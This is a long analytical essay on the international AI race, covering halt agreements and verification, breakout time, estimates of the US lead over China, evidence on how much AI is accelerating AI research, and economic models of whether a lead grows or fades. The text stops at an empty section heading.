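They give an example in which a government would race. In it, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. But if inspections reduced the chance of Chinese cheating to 5%, it would do better to hold back. Even without inspections, it would do better to hold back if it thought going ahead added a 15% risk of a ruinous war.

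The weakness of this reply is that it depends on governments seeing the danger in much the same way. A Chinese leader who put the risk of losing control at 1% and thought victory would be permanent might cheat even if he fully trusted the Americans. Katzke and Futerman accept that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detecting cheating. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see military secrets. They think this would be less of a problem for superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites could spot and that looked different from ordinary civilian ones. It's doubtful that they would look different. AI companies develop new models on the same kinds of chips that they use to serve customers, so a satellite picture wouldn't show which of the two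 a data centre was doing. Inspectors would need a way to check the chips, or help from whistleblowers.

A halt also raises the question of how to deal with cheating. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of conflict might be enough to deter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions, though they say there are few detailed proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja would threaten sabotage, and think rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without some means of stopping violations. Deterrence and agreement are therefore less separate than they first appear, and relying on deterrence brings back the risk of attacking on a false alarm.

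Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the other side would race at all. In 2025 they noted that researchers still moved between countries, that companies gave away many advanced models, and that governments had invested fairly little in the most advanced AI. Mateusz found that the Chinese leadership seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in world domination, though an American race could change that. This evidence is old for such a fast-moving subject, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

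Even a government that wanted an agreement would have to worry about what Barnett and Scher call breakout time, the time a country would need to build dangerous AI once it started trying. An agreement is stable only if the other countries can notice and respond within that time. Better algorithms shorten it. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Amodei guessed in 2025, fourfold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 three years later, which would be much easier to hide. A halt would presumably slow those improvements, but researchers could continue some of the work with small computers or none.

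Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That might not be enough if they already had AI systems able to do AI research, because they could then start again with a small number of chips. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, but admit that this would be difficult to verify. A government could keep a copy of a model on a few hard drives.

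## How far ahead the leader is, and what a month of lead is worth

Anyone who wants to race, sabotage a rival or negotiate has to assume something about how far ahead the United States is. In *AI 2027*, the American lead is two months when it matters most. AI Futures Project expects a lead of three to six months through 2028, and Anthropic wants one of 12 to 24 months. Most of the recent measurements of the real gap fall between four and eight months.

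The value of a month's lead depends on how much AI has sped up research. At 25 times the usual speed, a month's lead is worth more than two years of ordinary progress.

### American and Chinese models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model that has led the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data include GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, but much of the average comes from earlier years.

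In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models. The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model so far. DeepSeek's own technical report was more favorable to the model than CAISI's private tests were.

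Graylin's claim that the American lead has shrunk to two or three months is hard to reconcile with these figures. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to the average gap since 2023, so it is only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

### Why the measurements differ

How far ahead the leader appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large model and the best from China, and published its results on 35 benchmarks of Moonshot's own choosing. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used those results to compare it with three American models. Kimi K3 was ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, beating it on 30 benchmarks, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, beating it on 19, and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, beating it on only 12.

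Benchmarks can also hide differences in how useful models are. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at AI-written software changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. If two models pass the same tests but people can use more of one model's work, the real gap between the models is larger than the difference in their scores.

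The measured gap also depends on the date of the test. A Chinese company looks closest on the day it releases a new model, and then falls back each time an American company releases one. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro three months before Kimi K3 came out, so its estimate of an eight-month gap may have been out of date by the summer.

Some estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models instead of comparing countries. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or eight points on its index. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people might take this as a sign that China has nearly halved the gap.

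A lag measured in months can shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the difference in ability stays the same. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points takes about seven months. If the leaders gained the last eight points in four months, they must have been moving faster than the trend. Anthropic says Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones to themselves, which will make the open-weight lag a poorer guide to how far behind China is.

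Public tests also miss unreleased systems. CAISI compares publicly released models, but a company can use a better model for its own research months before anyone outside sees it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that an internal model in OpenAI's published data is a further step beyond GPT-6.2, the company's best public model. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so public tests could either overstate or understate the lead.

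Because of distillation, the measured lag understates how long China would need to advance with nothing to copy, though it is still the right measure of what China can do today. A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers might be only seven months behind Claude, but the company that made it might have needed much longer without those answers.

### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They left out one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI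 chips. At the others, vapour over a cooling tower and blurred fan blades helped to show which ones were running.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside Horinger. They estimated that it had about 113,000 working Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true H100 equivalent is between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of that range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

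Huawei's total production is also far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put it at roughly 4% of Nvidia's, the same figure as in Anthropic's paper. One cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, leaving Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11%.

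A change in American policy could make a much bigger difference. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a quarter each year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, then a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power should be almost two years behind. A developer eight months behind would have about 40% of the leader's computing power. Anthropic attributes the difference to gaps in the chip controls and to copying. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage a main obstacle. This supports Anthropic's view that the lag would grow if Washington enforced its controls, but doesn't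 show by how much.

### The gap between American companies

One American company's lead over another seems less stable than the country's lead over China. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, looks at each company's best scores on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI then dominated the index for a while. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, but it was then faster than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI.

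The leading company lost first place to a domestic rival in about a year, while no Chinese company has taken first place since 2023. This fits AI Futures Project's view that the big companies are all within about a year of one another. It also makes Greenblatt's figure of two to nine months for a company's lead seem reasonable, though nobody has measured the gap between companies as carefully as the gap between countries.

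Companies have a reason to keep better measurements secret. When OpenAI published its data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that doing so would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. The data also don't allow a direct comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic because, as Mowshowitz explains, different companies' models split up text differently and train on different data.

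### Turning months into years of progress

Benchmarks measure a lag by how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. For strategy, it is more useful to ask how long the follower will need to reach what the leader can do today. The two measures are the same if both sides progress at the same steady speed, but they can be very different when AI is accelerating research.

Suppose South can do today what North could do two months ago, and North's research has been running at 25 times normal speed since then. North is 50 months of ordinary progress ahead, or a little over four years. South will reach North's present position in two months if its research also runs at 25 times normal speed, in five months if it runs at ten times, and in 50 months if it has no AI help. If both sides' research ran at normal speed, a two-month lead would be two months of ordinary progress.

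In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. That lag equals 50 months of ordinary progress if the two months are measured at OpenBrain's pace, but only 20 months if they are measured at DeepCent's.

A lot also depends on whether the follower speeds up when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. Suppose North and South both start at ten times normal speed, with South two months behind. North then builds a system that raises its speed to 25 times normal. Two months later, South reaches the same level. It also speeds up to 25 times normal if it has enough chips to use its new system as well as North does, but otherwise it may stay at ten.

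| Time since North sped up | North's advantage if South also speeds up | North's advantage if South stays at ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.7 years of ordinary progress | 1.7 years |
| 2 months | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 months | 4.2 years | 9.2 years |
| 12 months | 4.2 years | 16.7 years |

If South speeds up too, it stays two months behind, and North's technological advantage stops growing once it reaches 4.2 years. If South stays at ten times normal speed, then at the end of the year it would need another 20 months to reach the position North holds by then. Even in that case, North would need almost 23 months from its speed-up to build the 30-year advantage that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive.

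These figures overstate the leader's advantage, because the multipliers in *AI 2027* apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms improving 25 times as fast make overall progress only 13 times as fast. A two-month lead is then worth 26 months of progress at the usual rate.

With a multiplier of two, which is close to current estimates, the eight-month lag that CAISI measured would be worth 16 months of ordinary progress. For eight months to equal the gap of 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, progress would have to be 30 to 45 times as fast as normal, in weapons and factories as well as in AI.

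### How fast AI progress is now

METR made the most detailed outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they interviewed about 15 people and looked at computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and scores for released and unreleased models.

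Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. The estimate covers clearly specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work could be slower.

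METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, and the research multiplier would be about 1.6, far below 25. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that real progress is now several months ahead of that scenario.

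Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A company trying to protect a lead would do this, but it leaves the public with one index and METR's judgement.

A simpler explanation for the index is nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale training of reasoning models that OpenAI had got a year earlier. On this account, each company doubled its rate of improvement once, and the best models overall are not improving at four times the old rate. Earlier data fit this explanation, since the frontier went from improving by six points a year to 14 after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong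 evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI only for the more recent period. Its reasons for that attribution are among the things Anthropic removed. If nostalgebraist is right, the past year mainly shows a follower catching up by adopting a leader's method, but if METR is right, the year may be the start of the process that makes a short lead valuable.

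### A sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, seem to show a much larger change. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities for every word in a test text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would score 0.11, so lower is better.

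Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The score fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Using seven as the multiplier would be wrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. The older scores make it plausible, because Mowshowitz notes that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later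 model was obviously far more capable.

This is possible because pretraining is only part of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining curve in December and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader measures of ability don't show the same sudden break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The new base models could still lead to much better products later, but the sevenfold figure alone isn't enough to determine how much a month of lead is worth.

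### Faster coding is not the same as faster progress

People often estimate the multiplier from how much more code a company produces. By July 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued from that figure, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone were making individual researchers more than twice as productive. So an eightfold increase in code might mean little more than a twofold increase in useful research work, and even that doesn't translate directly into better models.

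Estimates of AI's effect on productivity also vary a lot. In July, METR (2026) cited an Anthropic estimate of about fourfold and its own estimate of about twofold, both based on people's reports of their own work. Both teams urged great caution in interpreting these figures, and METR explained that an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI is very difficult to run well.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from overall progress to research labour. If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress while computing power has grown at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in which case the speed of algorithmic progress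 rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed then takes nine times as much labour.

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra concludes that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while the company's staff informally estimate 12 times. She compares the tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

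The same rule shows roughly what it would take to reach the multipliers in the short estimates. The table assumes that computing power keeps growing normally, algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, and ideas get no harder to find.

| Researchers are faster by | Algorithms improve faster by | Overall progress is faster by | Two months of the leader's work equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 3 months of ordinary progress |
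| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 4 months |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times | 11 months |
| 625 times | 25 times | 13 times | 2.2 years |

By this calculation, a two-month lead is worth four months, not the 20 that people might expect when they hear that AI has made researchers ten times faster.

### Could a shortage of chips cap the multiplier?

Under the square-root rule, more labour always helps, but each addition helps less. Some economists take the stricter view that research eventually can't go faster without more experiments. Suppose a project takes 12 months, nine of them spent thinking and programming and three waiting for experiments. If AI made thinking and programming instant, the project would still take three months, so the multiplier couldn't exceed four unless the company got more chips or learned to run fewer or smaller experiments.

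If this view is right, no project that spends more than 4% of its time waiting for chips could reach a multiplier of 25. A short lead would then never turn into decades of progress, however clever the AI researchers became.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the evidence from Anthropic already rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of experiments limits AI progress. AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress there, which couldn't have happened if waiting for experiments took up more than half the time. But a limit at five or ten times the original speed would be consistent with everything METR saw. Davidson thinks these later limits were always more plausible, and he still considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

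METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In her essay, Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound. Going from two to 25 would take far more than continuing at today's pace, and the evidence so far comes mainly from one company over about a year.

A company might also need larger training runs, not just more experiments, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. If much of the apparent progress in algorithms is of this kind, progress would slow when computing power stopped growing, no matter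 how many AI researchers the company had.

Davidson thinks this effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. He says he is guessing how they measure it, and asks them to publish the data. The effect could still matter for the size of a lead. A method that works only in very large training runs would do little for a follower with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power, even if the follower stole it immediately.

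## Whether a lead grows or fades

Better AI helps its owner build the next system, earn money and buy more chips, all of which make a lead grow. Rivals copy whatever they can, which makes the lead fade. Both happen at once, so the leader's position in ten years may depend less on how far ahead it starts than on which effect is stronger.

Sytsma's study of decisive economic advantage, which RAND published in February 2026, is the most detailed attempt to work out when a lead would keep growing. He gives the leader head starts of different lengths and counts how often it ends up dominant.

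### Two economies and the gaps between them

Sytsma imagines a leading bloc and a following one, and tracks the gaps between them instead of each bloc's own progress. Four of these gaps are in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much work it does in the economy), hardware (the chips, data centres and electricity available to run it) and capital (ordinary factories and machinery). Together these four determine the income gap, which is how many times richer the leader is per person.

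He assumes that AI can do any job a person can. Adding more AI then keeps raising output, because a shortage of people never limits it.

If hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether the gaps widen once the head start is over:

*yearly change in T = aT + bD*

*yearly change in D = cT − dD*

*T* is the technology gap and *D* the deployment gap, both in logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal. The number *b* is how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, *c* is how much a bloc's use of AI increases as the AI improves, and *d* is how quickly the follower catches up in deployment.

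The most important number is *a*, which measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. If *a* is −0.14 and nothing else affects the gap, the follower's copying halves it about every five years. If *a* is 0.5, the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI, and the gap doubles about every 17 months.

### How a gap keeps widening

If *a* is positive, any lead grows, however small. Sytsma treats this as the sign of an intelligence explosion.

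A lead can also grow when *a* is negative, as long as the leader learns enough from using its AI. Better technology leads to more use, and the data and experience from that use improve the technology again. This deployment loop widens the lead if *b × c* is greater than the size of *a* times *d*. In one of Sytsma's examples, the follower would otherwise close either gap at 20% a year, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. The gap widens because *b × c* is 0.81, far more than the 0.04 on the other side.

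When hardware is scarce, the leader can't run more AI than it has chips for, but it can spend some of its extra income on chips, which lets it use more AI, improve its technology and earn still more. With this loop, the gap widens if *b × m* is greater than *|a| × (h − m)*. Here *m* is how strongly extra income turns into hardware, and *h* is how quickly the follower catches up in hardware.

In another of Sytsma's examples, *a* is −0.15, *b* is 0.2, *h* is 0.15 and *m* is 0.05. The comparison is then 0.010 against 0.015, so the follower slowly catches up. If *m* rose to 0.07, it would be 0.014 against 0.012, and the gap would widen. On his scale, that is roughly equivalent to a country raising its annual spending on AI infrastructure from 5% to 7% of output. With unlimited hardware, the gap in this example would widen even without the extra spending, so a general shortage of chips can hold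 a leader back.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values picked at random from wide ranges. He used head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and two assumptions about investment. With fast capital adjustment, investors build new factories almost as soon as AI makes them worthwhile. With slow adjustment, the money comes gradually out of savings.

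In his model, a six-month head start means that the leader has outside advantages, such as better research institutions or easier access to chips, that last six months and then fade. It doesn't mean that the follower is six months behind. A medium-sized advantage would by itself make the leader's technology about 13% better after three months and 2.7 times better after two years. The model leaves out how fast each bloc is advancing, so nobody can convert these figures into months of lead.

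Sytsma counts a lead as extreme if the leader becomes 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. If the two start out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. He says the exact threshold is unimportant, since using 50 instead of 100 adds only about one percentage point to the results.

| Head start | Gap closes (fast capital) | 100-fold gap (fast capital) | Gap closes (slow capital) | 100-fold gap (slow capital) |
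|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs the gap is still widening after 20 years, but slowly, and the leader is on average only about 30% richer.

A head start eight times as long therefore raises the share of extreme outcomes by 16 to 20 percentage points. The gap closes in about a fifth of runs regardless of the head start. The model's design nearly guarantees this second result, because the conditions for a widening gap depend on the strength of the loops, not on the head start. The small differences in the table are about what chance would produce.

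When self-reinforcing technology is present, the leader takes about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. The other loops take longer.

### How much the assumptions decide

The simulations draw *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive *a* means that better AI makes a technology lead grow, so about 62% of the simulations assume this from the start. Of the 2,024 extreme outcomes, 96% come from simulations with this assumption. The hardware loop accounts for 80 of the rest and the deployment loop for two.

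Sytsma's counts imply that about 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without it. Self-reinforcement made far more difference than the length of the head start. At the same rates, if only a quarter of the runs had assumed self-reinforcement, about 24% of all runs would have ended in a 100-fold gap instead of 51%.

Sytsma gets the upper limit of 0.50 by supposing that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast as it does now. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for a country's technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have copied what they can. If only an eighth remained, the limit would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the runs would be self-reinforcing. People disagree about how much rivals can copy, and the calculation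 assumes a value for it.

Sytsma says he isn't forecasting, so the 62.0% in the table is not a 62% chance that a country with a two-year head start will dominate the world economy. The simulations are useful for comparing mechanisms. They suggest that economic dominance on this scale would be possible but rare without an intelligence explosion, and that a longer head start helps mainly by letting the gap get large sooner.

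Two simplifications probably exaggerate the extreme outcomes. The model holds the strength of the loops constant for 20 years, and Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then. He also leaves out alliances and other political responses, which a country falling that far behind would surely try. The model also omits accidents and loss of control over AI.

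### Acting once the gap is large

Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower doesn't respond until the leader is five times richer. The tougher of two policies, "full-stack denial", combines tight limits on advanced chips with limits on the supplies needed to expand data centres. Even its strongest version prevents a 100-fold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology, and delays it by a little over a year in the rest. Without self-reinforcing technology, it prevents the gap in 93% of runs, though that figure is based on only about 80 runs.

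The milder policy is meant to limit how widely the leader's AI spreads to other countries' markets. It prevents fewer than 1% of the extreme outcomes that occur with self-reinforcing technology and 19% of those that occur without it.

If the follower acts much earlier, strong denial succeeds in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for an intelligence explosion, but less strongly for the slower loops, where strong denial works almost as well late as early.

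The policy resembles American chip controls, except that the follower is using it against the leader. It isn't clear how China could do the same to the United States, since Chinese companies depend so heavily on American chips.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson gives a much simpler argument for how a country could reach economic dominance. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion.

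After AGI, a country could turn output into more labour by building AI systems and robots, and use that labour to produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger, although he says most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He illustrates this with the equation *Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*, where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start and *k* is the same for every country. Under this equation, an economy that is 50% bigger grows 50% faster.

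Suppose North starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while South starts with 40% and grows at 4%. Under Davidson's equation, North's share rises slowly at first and then very quickly.

| Years | North's output | South's output | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

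Soon after that, the equation gives North infinite output, so the dates can't be taken literally. One country could get almost all of world output only if the economy doubled every couple of years. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology possible could plausibly double it in weeks.

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries that trade with each other grow as a group, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc containing the other three quarters. The leader needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might get there, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he puts the American equivalent at about 70%. That figure makes sense if American output rises from one third of everyone else's to eight thirds, since a share of one quarter can't itself rise eightfold. The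 United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes specialised companies in many places, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But if the economy was doubling every year, output would recover in about 19 months. A leader that could survive the loss of trade would also be in a strong position to demand better terms without actually cutting trade off.

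He finds copying the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt existing technologies. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, its graph of how performance improved with more thinking made similar systems much easier to build.

American companies would also have strong reasons to let their technology spread. An AI system that can design a robot is worth more with factories and workers to build it, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, so many of the new robots would be made there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block the sales, making the country poorer for a while to increase its share of future world output. He thinks this would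 take a very determined effort, which might happen if a small group had seized power or if the US acted with its allies against authoritarian countries.

Even a lead that survived all this might be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader ran out of new technologies to discover. Davidson thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth and the rest goes out into space.

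He also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it began with $1 trillion of factories and machines and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, it would have to double that stock every month to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He originally expected the stock to double about once a year, the rate he predicted for just after AGI. He later decided that the rate at the end of the intelligence explosion, when AI would be much better, was more relevant. He now thinks a company could more plausibly outgrow the world than he first did, but still considers it unlikely.

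### Does copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying. He repeated his 2019 argument that leaks and spying happen at human speed, and added that reverse engineering does too. If the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers could buy its latest robot and work out how to build one, but this would take them as long as it always had, and the robot would be obsolete by then. He also expects spying to decline, because few people will know anything worth stealing once AI systems do the research.

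Davidson replied that the followers would have AI as well. He saw no reason why AI that makes inventing something 100 times faster wouldn't speed up copying just as much, since the copier at least starts with some clues. Kokotajlo accepted that for followers with equally good AI, but he was imagining a leader months ahead of everyone else during an intelligence explosion, when a few months might mean an enormous difference in the quality of their AI.

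Much therefore depends on how good the follower's AI is. The table shows the case of a product that people would need three years to copy without AI, while the leader keeps progressing at 100 times normal speed.

| Speed at which the follower copies | Time to copy the product | Leader's further progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 years | 300 years of ordinary progress |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 months | 30 years |
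| 100 times faster | 11 days | 3 years |

A follower that copies ten times faster than normal ends up 30 years behind. Kokotajlo told Davidson that a 20-year lead in military technology, or perhaps a 40-year one, has arguably been enough for a small country to beat a large one. At twice normal speed, which is closer to current estimates, the leader would make only six years' progress in the three years that a follower with no AI help spent copying. Kokotajlo's argument is strong for a very fast transition but fairly weak for anything like the present pace.

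The leader also has to keep up its speed. Davidson thinks AI software improvement will eventually slow, and that other countries will then have AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of factory building still to come. Kokotajlo expects software improvement and factory building to overlap, so that by the time a rival caught up in AI, the leader would already have most of the machinery that mattered. He thought a head start of years would definitely let even a small country outgrow the world, and that a head start of months might, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

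### The case that leads in AI do not last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that rivals already catch up too quickly for a lead in AI to matter. He opposes the idea that governments should drop safety rules to get ahead, which makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts.

His main evidence is comparisons between American and Chinese models. On a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time, and more than ten times as much private investment.

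The gap between US and Chinese models clearly shrank a lot after 2023, but it did not close. A chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, shows the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widening to about nine by November 2025. Later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 put it at five. Tests with a maximum score also exaggerate how fast a follower is catching up, because two models that both get nearly everything right must have similar scores.

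Abiri gives several reasons for the narrowing. AI keeps getting cheaper, and building a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 but $450,000 in 2022. Developers released about two thirds of new general-purpose models openly in 2023. Researchers often change jobs and take their skills with them. Almost half of the top AI researchers in 2022 had done their first degree in China.

Cheaper training lets a follower reach the leader's old position, but it doesn't close the gap on its own, because the leader can use the same methods. On the GPT-3 figures, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would have been about two years behind. China's lag is much shorter, so copying, smuggled or rented chips, or better Chinese methods must explain the difference.

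The evidence on theft is thin. Abiri cites a 2023 breach in which a hacker obtained details of OpenAI's internal work, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which soon led to many derivative models. These incidents show that companies can lose secrets and weights, but neither is a case of China catching up by stealing an American company's best model. A theft would also not close the hardware gap. In Sytsma's model, a leader with more chips could start to pull away again, although it might not have time if the stolen system was already dangerous.

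Abiri accepts that a one-year lead could be worth a sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits in that time. His argument is strongest against people who want a lead to last for decades, and it does little to weaken Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of a few months during an intelligence explosion.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

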